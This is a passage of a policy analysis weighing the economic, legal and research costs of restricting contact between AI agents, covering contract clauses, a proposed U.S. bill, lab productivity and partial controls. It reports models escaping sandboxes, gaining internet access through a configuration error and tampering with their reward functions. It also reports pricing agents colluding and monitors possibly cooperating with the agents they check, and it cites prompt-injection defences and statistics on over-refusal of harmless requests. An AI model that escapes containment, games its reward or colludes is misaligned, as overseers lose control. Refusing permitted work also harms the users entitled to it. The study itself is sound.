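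In a model by Annie Liang, which Hadfield and Koh summarise, each person has an "AI clone" that represents them slightly inaccurately and can search an unlimited population of other people's clones for the best match. As the number of relevant traits grows, even small inaccuracies ruin the search. With enough traits, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. If the model is right, a ban on contact between agents would do little harm to dating or to hiring for senior posts, where many traits matter. It would do more harm in freight or office supplies, where buyers choose mainly on price and delivery date.

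Bargaining between agents could also destroy some of the gains. Suppose a seller would accept $80 for a machine and a buyer would pay $100, so a deal is worth $20 to them together. Each side does better if it sends a negotiator who cares less about reaching a deal. Owners can only go so far in this with human negotiators, but they can in principle give an AI agent almost any preferences. If both owners tell their agents to hold out for $15 of the $20, there is no deal and the $20 is lost. Hadfield and Koh warn that this freedom to choose an agent's preferences could lead to a "race to the bottom".

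Software agents could make promises that people can't, by reading each other's source code. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, two people who care only about their own result will both betray. But suppose each submits a program that cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. Both programs then cooperate, and neither player gains by changing theirs, because they would lose the other's cooperation. Two firms that could not afford to take each other to court might trade on this basis. Competitors could also use the method to keep prices high, in addition to tacit coordination, which needs no contact. The method works only if the program each side shows is the one it runs, and a language model's behaviour is much harder to work out from its code than a ten-line program's.

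These models make any single figure for the future loss hard to defend. They suggest, however, that a restriction would cost more in markets for standard goods than in those for unusual ones, and that the total loss would grow with the number of firms whose agents could otherwise deal with each other.

### Contracts that ban agents

Many large corporate buyers already bar their suppliers from using agentic AI at all, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), which calls the clause "almost boilerplate". This is the impression of lawyers who draft and negotiate such contracts, and they give no count.

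A clause of this kind goes further than a ban on contact, because it also forbids agents that work alone. Lewis Silkin gives the example of a supplier whose agent handles scheduling, invoices or restocking inside the supplier's own systems. The clause forbids this agent even though it never accesses the buyer's data.

The lawyers cite a productivity gain of roughly 15% as evidence that such clauses are expensive. The figure comes from a paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators work together. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) is a discussion paper that the regulators do not want read as policy, and it doesn't deal with contract clauses, as the lawyers acknowledge in the Mondaq version of their article. According to PPC Land's account of the paper, the gain was 14 to 15% and came from an AI assistant in customer support.

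In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 human customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Those with access to it resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. An earlier version of the paper put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices at 34%. The most experienced staff became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

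The study is good evidence that an assistant helps inexperienced staff. It provides very little evidence about the cost of the clauses, because the assistant advised people who did the work themselves, and a ban on autonomous agents might well allow that. It provides even less evidence about coordination, since no AI agents worked together, so the 15% does not measure the cost of keeping agents apart.

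The cost of a clause also depends on how the supplier responds. If one of ten customers insists on a ban, the supplier can keep a separate process without agents for that customer, or stop using agents for all ten. In the second case, the other nine customers pay for a restriction they didn't request. A contract has an advantage over a law because the supplier can offer the buyer a lower price for dropping the clause. If the buyer still refuses, it presumably values the protection at more than the discount. Comparing prices and delivery times between suppliers with and without such clauses would be one of the best ways to measure what a restriction costs.

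### Software that sets rents

Rent-setting software is a closer test of a ban on coordination between competitors, although the programs are not language models. Landlords gave the software data on their leases, and it recommended a rent for each flat. Critics accused the supplier of running a cartel because competing landlords used its software. In 2024, San Francisco banned software that uses competitors' non-public data to recommend rents. Several other American cities passed similar rules, and New York State adopted a ban in 2025.

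*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, examines the benefits and harms of pricing software, using data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Landlords who adopted the software changed their rents more readily, raising them in booms and lowering them in downturns. This can be efficient, because cutting rents quickly leaves fewer flats empty. But a model in which users of the same software maximised their joint profit fitted the rents better than one in which each landlord acted alone. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat.

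For a tenant, that is $300 a year. Most of it is a transfer from tenant to landlord, so stopping it would benefit the economy less than it would benefit tenants. A ban would make rents adjust more slowly, but some of the software's speed would remain, because a landlord may still run a program on its own vacancies and on advertised rents. Forecasting demand doesn't require a competitor's private data, so the efficiency gain and the price effect come partly from different sources. That is a reason to expect a narrow ban to cost less than the software's full benefit. However, the data end before the bans began, so they can't be used to measure the bans' effects. A program that reads only public rents might also still learn to keep them high.

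### Who pays

Compliance costs are proportionally highest for small firms, because much of the work is the same whatever the size of the business. A $100,000 annual bill for legal advice, monitoring and records would be 0.01% of revenue for a firm with $1 billion in sales and 5% for one with $2 million. Firms in discussions with the DRCF said that existing privacy rules already take a lot of time to navigate, and that smaller organisations, start-ups and sole traders particularly need guidance.

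A rule that allows contact only within one owner's systems gives large firms another advantage. Suppose one group has ten divisions that do the same jobs as ten independent companies. There are 45 possible pairs in each case, and the rule allows agents to deal with each other in every pair of divisions but in no pair of independent companies. The independent companies therefore need a person or older software to handle every order, delivery and payment between them, while the group handles the same business automatically.

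By Coase's reasoning, if agents make it cheap to coordinate inside a firm and a rule keeps it expensive between firms, more activity will move inside firms. Some companies would stop buying from outside suppliers, and others would merge with them. The resulting loss would be spread over many years and would seem to result from ordinary business decisions, so a count of compliance costs would not include it. No study has measured the effect, and its size depends on how much of the cost of dealing with a supplier agents can remove.

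A total ban on contact between agents would distribute the cost differently. Large organisations would lose more today because they use agents more. Small firms that have not started using them would mainly lose the chance to catch up, but they may depend on that chance. A company with five employees has no purchasing department, and an agent that could negotiate with suppliers would give it a capability its large competitors already have.

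Restrictions on outside contact would also strengthen the owners of large platforms. Max von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that the big technology companies already bundle their agents with services they control and restrict rivals' access to those services. Google ties Gemini to its search engine and Android, Meta ties Muse to WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft ties Copilot to Office. A rule against contact between agents with different owners would legally require these companies to exclude rivals, which von Thun says they already do by choice. He also expects agents to be harder to leave than chatbots, because an agent accumulates knowledge of its user and connections to bank, calendar and email accounts. Customers who chose an agent while the rule was in force might therefore stay with it after the rule was lifted.

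He co-wrote a report recommending the regulation he argues for, and he concedes that the market for agents is still competitive. But the incentive he describes is real enough. Shahidi and colleagues also expect that whether a platform admits or excludes rival agents will affect how concentrated the industry becomes.

### A law that would open the platforms

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, wants the law to require much of the contact that a restriction between owners would prohibit. He published a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill is before the Senate commerce committee.

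The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) covers consumer services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, including shops, social media, personal finance and AI services. It would give every user of such a platform the right to send an agent of their choice, which could shop, post and change settings "on the same terms as a user". The platform would have to provide an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If it gave its own assistant a better connection, it would have to offer competing agents an equivalent one. Because AI services are covered, a very popular AI assistant would itself have to admit other companies' agents. A ban on contact between agents with different owners would forbid this, so the two rules could not both apply to the same platform.

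The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) expects the law to give investors and talented people more opportunities to build businesses. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) finds support for this kind of rule in the history of the telephone. American regulators made the telephone monopoly accept other companies' devices in 1968, and Congress later required local telephone companies to let customers take their numbers to a competitor. Both measures increased competition. More recently, however, the European Union has had trouble enforcing similar duties against Apple and Meta.

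An outside telephone was also far less dangerous to the network than an outside agent is to a platform. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle how far compulsory access would give attackers more ways in. It also does not settle who pays when an agent misunderstands its instructions, or when a seller tricks it with hidden text on a web page. If platforms had to bear these losses, they would probably recover them through higher prices, and any comparison with a ban should include that cost of openness.

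The draft contains several safeguards, each of which adds some expense:

- Agent providers must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection authority. The draft counts a person who runs an agent only for their own use as a provider, so hobbyists would have to register too.
- Agents must keep real-time records, protect the user's data and avoid benefiting themselves at the user's expense. Goodman doubts that even willing providers can fully ensure this.
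- A platform may set security standards and refuse an agent that fails them, but it must report the refusal to the FTC, and the provider can appeal.
- A platform may charge for heavy use, in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access.

One of the duties limits coordination. An agent may not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user has given express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent must accept the same duties. An AI travel agent would have to ask the user before leaving the hotel booking to a specialist firm's agent. Companies could still divide the work between them, but the extra questions could become tiresome for the user if a single trip involved eight agents.

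The Office of Senator Mark Warner promises a regulator quick enough to approve innovative services. The draft gives the FTC up to 180 days to evaluate a registration, although a provider might be able to start earlier based on its own declaration. If it has to wait, a start-up with enough money for a year could spend about half that year waiting for approval.

The bill would also do little for the ten independent companies in the example above. It opens large consumer platforms to consumers' agents but would give no new right to a small manufacturer that wants its purchasing agent to negotiate with a supplier's agent. To protect such firms from an ownership rule, a legislator would have to write an exception for dealings between businesses and then specify which of those dealings are trade and which are collusion.

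## How far a restriction would slow AI development and research

AI laboratories use agents to build their next models, so a restriction that slowed those agents could also delay the products and research that depend on the new models. The length of the delay would depend on what share of the work needs contact between agents, and no laboratory appears to have published that share.

### Where agents take part in building AI

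Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a leading model into research and engineering. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing the training run. Agents now take part in both, but they could do much of their share without interacting with one another.

Contact between agents probably matters most in writing code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code and that human review has become the bottleneck. Reviewing another agent's code is a form of contact, so a strict ban would leave all the reviewing to people, who already can't keep up. Ordinary programs could still run tests on the code.

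Experiments depend less on contact between agents. A researcher who wants to compare fifty settings for a training run can give each to a separate agent and let a program collect the results. Contact matters when the next experiment depends on what other agents have just found, because under a restriction a person would have to pass on those findings.

In reinforcement learning, a model's many attempts at tasks in simulated environments can run separately, and so can most tests of a finished model. Agents need to share an environment only if the developer wants to train or measure how they behave together.

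In September 2026, Anthropic began to publish figures on how much of this work its models do. It uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without people). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

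Anthropic produced these figures itself. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work carries a risk. It also counted about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Neither the share of work Claude leads nor the number of agents shows how much of the work needs contact between agents. One agent can lead a task alone, and a ban on contact would not slow 30,000 agents that never read each other's work.

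### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a share s of a project's time goes to work that needs coordination, and this work takes k times as long without it. If the project originally takes 1 unit of time, it now takes

(1 − s) + sk

With s = 0.3 and k = 2, the total is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, so a ten-month project takes thirteen months. These values, like the others in the table, are illustrative because nobody has published measurements of s or k for a laboratory.

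| Share of time that needs coordination (s) | Slowdown of that work (k) | Total time | A ten-month project takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.10 | 11 months |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.06 | 10.6 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.30 | 13 months |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2.20 | 22 months |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.60 | 16 months |

Like the measure of performance loss, k compares coordinating agents with the best arrangement the rule still allows, so it equals 1 on tasks where a single agent is as fast as a group.

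The share s is harder to get right, because it is a share of time and can be far smaller than the share of work that agents do. For example, if a project takes people 100 days, and teams of agents take over half of it and do that half ten times as fast, the project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 days. The agents' part takes 5 of those 55 days, so s is about 0.09. If a ban returned this part to people, k would be 10 and the formula would give 1.82. Multiplying the 55 days by 1.82 gives the original 100 days. Using s = 0.5 because agents do half the work would instead give 5.5 and predict a project of about 300 days, three times as long as it took without agents. For the same reason, Anthropic's 26% cannot be used as s.

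The formula also assumes that all the work happens in sequence. If a restriction means a team needs six weeks instead of three to write the code for a training run, but the computers won't be available for eight weeks, the run still starts on time.

Even a real delay in the work slows AI progress by less than the same factor, because progress also depends on computing power. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that the work would have to go about five times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, which Redwood reads as a factor of about 40 and doubts. If the relation is a power law (an assumption made here to keep the calculation simple), work that takes 1.3 times as long would slow progress by a factor of

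1.3^(ln 2 / ln 5) ≈ 1.12

on Redwood's guess, and by about 1.05 if the factor is 40. Ten months of progress would then take between 10.5 and 11.2 months instead of thirteen.

### A rough ceiling on the slowdown

How much AI has sped up one laboratory so far also puts an upper limit on the estimate, because a restriction on contact between agents can't take away more help than AI provides.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The team estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current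 acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

Anthropic progresses at 1.9 times its old pace, and AI help accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without that help, it would progress at 1.18 times its old pace, and the same progress would take about 1.6 times as long (1.9 ÷ 1.18). A ban on contact between agents should slow progress much less than that, because people could still use agents that work alone.

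This ceiling depends heavily on METR's method. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, which puts the ceiling between about 1.1 and 2.1. Including models from other laboratories gives an acceleration of 1.4 and a ceiling of about 1.3. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gave before October 2025, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

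Outsiders can't properly check the estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

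The assessment also illustrates how work can speed up more than progress does. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the pace of progress had only about doubled. Staff may overrate their own gains, and the newest model may not yet have had its full effect, but the gap is wide enough that it is unwise to treat productivity figures as measures of progress.

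The ceiling will probably rise. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this conclusion on the models it expects and on its overall rate of progress, and that a day earlier it had judged that its newest released model fell short of the threshold. A restriction would delay research more next year than it would now if the additional help from AI comes from groups of agents, but the delay may hardly change if the help comes from stronger single agents.

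### The pauses of 2026

No laboratory seems to have tried doing research under a ban on contact between agents. The nearest evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own work for safety reasons.

| Laboratory and date | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement-learning environments | About a month |
| OpenAI, by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
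| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model | At least six weeks |

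The companies resumed work in stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had restarted the large run but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending a manual review or an updated monitor.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. The company now bars internet access during this training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

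Neither company has given a cost for its pauses. Experts consulted by Fortune (2026) guessed that OpenAI had spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but that excludes the engineers' time and the delay.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" over competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which quotes this, doubts how much the pauses mean, because outsiders never saw the original date for the next training run and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for the run to start. The blog accepts that the company did postpone something, because Anthropic also disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

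The laboratories kept producing models despite the pauses. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, a period that includes its pause in reinforcement learning. It also released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. The models might have been ready sooner without the pauses, but their completion suggests that a laboratory can stop part of its training for a few weeks and continue much of the rest.

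All these measures restricted training, tests, or access to tools and the internet, and none prohibited coordination itself. A pause is stricter than a ban on contact between agents because it also stops agents that work alone, but it is temporary. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days add up to 25 days. A lasting restriction that made all work take 1.3 times as long would add about 110 days to each year's work, and one that made it take 1.12 times as long would add about 44.

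The pauses are better evidence about the first weeks of a restriction than about its lasting effect. A laboratory that suddenly had to separate its agents would face a similar interruption, but one with a year's notice could move much of its work while the old systems kept running.

### What a delay costs

When AI development slows, its benefits come later. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a new drug takes one year to discover with AI and nine years to test and approve. If discovery takes 1.3 times as long, patients get the drug 0.3 years later. That is only 3% of the ten years, but if the drug saves 10,000 lives a year, about 3,000 more people die because of the delay. This assumes that the restriction slows the discovery itself. Medical researchers who use one agent at a time would be slowed only if the restriction delayed the next model they would use.

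A restriction could also slow defenders against cyberattacks. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The exercise revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February without realising it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version at that time. They have since published updates. Without the exercise, the flawed software might have stayed in use for much longer.

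But the same skills help attackers, and a delay in AI development would postpone both uses. Whether the public gains from the delay depends on whether attackers or defenders would use the new models first, and on how quickly software companies fix the flaws defenders find.

### What a delay buys

Advocates of slowing down argue that safety work needs time to catch up. Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" in an essay of 12 September 2026, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had already signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing.

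Anthropic's freeze in April shows how a delay can help. The company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and some of them rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairing them.

To test the effects of such defects, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

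This is good evidence that a month spent on a known defect can make a model safer. But it comes from one company, and another language model simulated the results of the agents' actions. The freeze also had a clear purpose, while a general restriction on coordination would slow the work without identifying a defect to repair.

Critics disagree with Amodei for opposite reasons. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax", and that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and objects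 that its race towards superintelligence leads others to race too.

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a more specific delay. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. Researchers could presumably keep using the previous model during the wait, so they would lose only the new model's extra help, which would set research back less than a complete stop. The rule would apply even to a single agent working alone, so it is much broader than a limit on coordination, though it would last for a much shorter time.

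Any delay gives governments more time to write laws and software companies more time to repair flaws. Safety researchers benefit only if the restriction slows their work less than it slows work on capabilities. If both take 1.3 times as long, safety researchers will have finished only as much as they would have without the restriction by the time the next model arrives.

### The effect on safety research

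A restriction might slow safety research more than other AI research. In a sample week in July 2026, safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that AI itself drove.

If the second category is part of the first, AI drives about twice as large a share of safety research as of other research. Suppose AI drives 20% of all research, measured by computing power. Safety research makes up 6 percentage points of the total, and AI drives 2.4 of them, or 40%. AI drives 17.6 of the other 94 points, or about 19%. If a restriction doubled the time for everything AI drives, and if computing power were a fair stand-in for time, safety research would take 1.4 times as long and other research 1.19 times.

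The 20% figure is invented, and a single week may not be typical. Computing power is also an imperfect measure, as Anthropic acknowledges, because some safety research depends more on people. AI-driven research does not always involve several agents, either. Still, the figures do not support the idea that a restriction would slow only the dangerous part of the work.

Some safety research is impossible without contact between agents. Anthropic's experiments on sabotage and price-fixing needed several agents that could affect one another. Tests of isolation also need more than one agent, because a lone agent can look for a way out but can't fully test whether a message would reach another agent. In OpenAI's September exercise, agents escaped from sandboxes, reached the live internet and "found ways to communicate across isolation boundaries".

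A strict ban could remove a safeguard, the automated monitoring of agents. On Anthropic's main internal platform, an automated monitor checks every action agents take before it takes effect. In August, it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most urgent cases. If people had to read all 100,000 at ten minutes each, the company would need more than 400 full-time readers.

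Some of OpenAI's automated investigators, which examine an agent's whole sequence of actions, may well be agents themselves, unlike a simple classifier that blocks an action. The company expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models. A restriction that didn't exempt monitors could therefore ban one of the main tools for detecting the coordination it forbids.

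Laboratories already give safety work special treatment in their own restrictions. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, and Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety research. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself draws the line between safety and capabilities. That line can be hard to draw even in good faith. For example, a method that makes agents check each other's code more carefully reduces dangerous mistakes, but it also helps the laboratory build the next model faster.

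### Displacement to other countries and open models

Slowing AI development in one country achieves less if the work continues elsewhere. Anthropic once promised to pause training if it could no longer control its models, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic now calls for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, but no binding rule requires them to slow down.

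The most likely alternative to a restricted model is an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months, according to a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the top closed model led the top open-weight one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The first figure measures time and the second measures scores, and a small difference in scores can take months to make up.

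Chinese companies were also close behind in March. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which model is better, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503, compared with 1,449 for Alibaba's and 1,424 for DeepSeek's. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a 54-point gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58% of the time. These votes are a weak guide to how well the models would work in groups of agents, and the gaps may have changed since then.

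A simple calculation shows how long a lead would last. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, both sides would normally advance at the same pace, and a restriction makes the leader's progress take m times as long. The follower catches up after

L · m/(m − 1)

months. With a lead of four months and m = 1.3, this takes about 17 months. With m = 1.12, it takes just over three years. A mild restriction would thus leave the leader ahead for some time, while a severe one could cost it the lead before legislators had finished reviewing the law.

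The calculation assumes that the follower's progress does not depend on the leader's. If open developers mainly copy methods that the leading laboratories discover, slowing those laboratories would slow the open developers too, and the lead would last longer. But if researchers or investors moved to unrestricted companies, the lead would shrink faster.

Displacement would also occur inside the country that imposed the restriction. Anyone who downloads an open model can run a group of agents on private computers, where a regulator would have trouble finding them. The developer of a closed model controls the servers, so it can enforce a limit on every customer at once. A restriction that drove users from closed to open models would therefore reduce the number of agents that anyone can monitor, even if it reduced total coordination.

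## Partial restrictions and what they cost

People have less reason to move to an unmonitored open model if a restriction still lets them do most of their work. Rules milder than isolation let agents exchange information but limit its form, its route or how often the agents interact. Researchers have measured the losses caused by several such rules, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025. These losses vary widely and are not always smaller than those from isolation.

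### Fixed formats and labelled data

Suppose one agent reads incoming e-mail and another manages the calendar. If the e-mail agent is allowed to send the calendar agent any text, it may pass on an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an e-mail. If it is only allowed to answer yes or no to the question "Is there a meeting request?", the stranger can at worst cause a wrong answer.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice from a list of k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a choice from eight options carries at most three bits. But ten thousand yes-or-no answers can carry 10,000 bits, enough for about 1,250 characters of text, so a rule that limits the format of messages also needs to limit their number.

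Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built this idea into FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES labels all data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential, and blocks any action that the labels forbid. It first hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. A second model, without tools, can read the text and extract what the task needs. The planning model can still open the text itself, but the labels may then block some of its later actions.

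The researchers tested FIDES on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that use planted instructions. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed when nobody attacked it. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack (workplace chat) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
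| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The rules stopped every attack, while 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without rules. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's completion rate was 8 points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same rules. But a firm that has no such rules today would compare FIDES with its unrestricted agent, whose completion rate was 34 points higher than that of FIDES. Under attack, this gap shrinks to 22 points because attacks also disrupt the unrestricted agent's normal work.

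Some of this loss is intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. The loss is also smaller with better models. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES beat the ordinary agent under the same rules by 16 points.

The experiment is limited as evidence about coordination because it tested single agents and their tools, not groups. The researchers also left the yes-or-no format out of the tested version because few of the tasks needed it. The 34-point loss therefore comes from labels, and the loss from fixed formats alone still seems to be unmeasured.

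With labels, an agent that has read one untrusted document may lose permission to do many harmless things. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead records which messages, files and approvals influenced each action. It can block an e-mail to an outsider only if both an untrusted source and a secret file influenced the e-mail. The paper reports that on AgentDojo the system was as secure as information-flow control and let agents complete substantially more tasks. The system also covers messages between agents, but it fails if the person who writes the rules forgets a case or if an agent can act without the monitor detecting it.

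*Environment Steering* (2026) reports that rules on the flow of data improved both safety and usefulness. A language model wrote the rules for each task, such as one that barred a summary of one patient's visit from mentioning other patients. The researchers checked the rules by hand, which is work that a benchmark score doesn't include. Still, the result suggests that crude rules cause much of the 34-point loss.

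### A central checker

Another rule lets agents write anything but sends every message through a checker that can block it. This can slow the spread of errors and attacks, as the orchestrators did in Kim and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to computing is the best figure for the overhead, but it covers monitoring of much more than messages between agents.

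A hub can also make labels spread. If the hub is an agent with a memory, then once a confidential file passes through it, the system must treat everything the hub sends afterwards as confidential too. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this "label creep" with five working agents and tasks of 20 steps, four of which introduced sensitive data. The share of steps that ran under a sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher with a hub than with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate.

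Direct links between agents avoid the detour through a hub but leave more to monitor, since twenty agents have 190 possible links with one another and only 20 with a hub. Giving all the sensitive tools to one agent, such as a dedicated banking agent, reduced the spread of sensitive labels in every arrangement. The 5 points are a rough indication at best, because Gregory and colleagues ran no language models and a sensitive label does no harm until it blocks something useful.

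A law requiring every system to use a hub could make some systems less safe. *Architecture matters for multi agent security* compared six models and found that the safest arrangement in one environment was the riskiest in another. How well a system did its job did not predict how secure it was. If the checker is an AI agent, it may also cooperate with the agents it is supposed to check.

### Agents told to distrust messages

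Each agent can also do its own checking. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects cooperation in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They sent one agent a message designed to make the group mix an explosive. The agent often passed the instruction on in its own words, and the laboratory blew up in 23% of the simulations without a defence.

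The researchers tried two kinds of defence. Safety instructions told the agents to beware of suspicious messages. "Vaccines" gave each agent a false memory of having handled a different malicious request safely. Both came in a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop malicious requests from spreading. To measure cooperation, the researchers sent agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many they followed. The figures are averages over five OpenAI models.

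| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Passive instructions prevented about 10 explosions per 100 simulations, but the agents also refused about 35 more harmless requests per 100. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o became perfectly safe in this test but followed only 26% of harmless requests with passive instructions and 17% with active ones. The active vaccine prevented more explosions without measurably increasing refusals of harmless requests.

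*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term "multi-agent security tax" for a trade-off between control and collaboration that researchers have observed in practice. The vaccine result suggests that this trade-off may be avoidable. However, all five models tested date from 2024 or earlier, the attacks were simple, and following odd requests is only one part of working together. Current models may need less warning or react to it differently.

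### Messages that people can read

A rule that agents must write to each other in plain language lets them discuss anything, as long as an overseer can follow the discussion. The rule works well against explicit agreements, such as the minimum prices that Anthropic's pricing agents settled on in their private channel.

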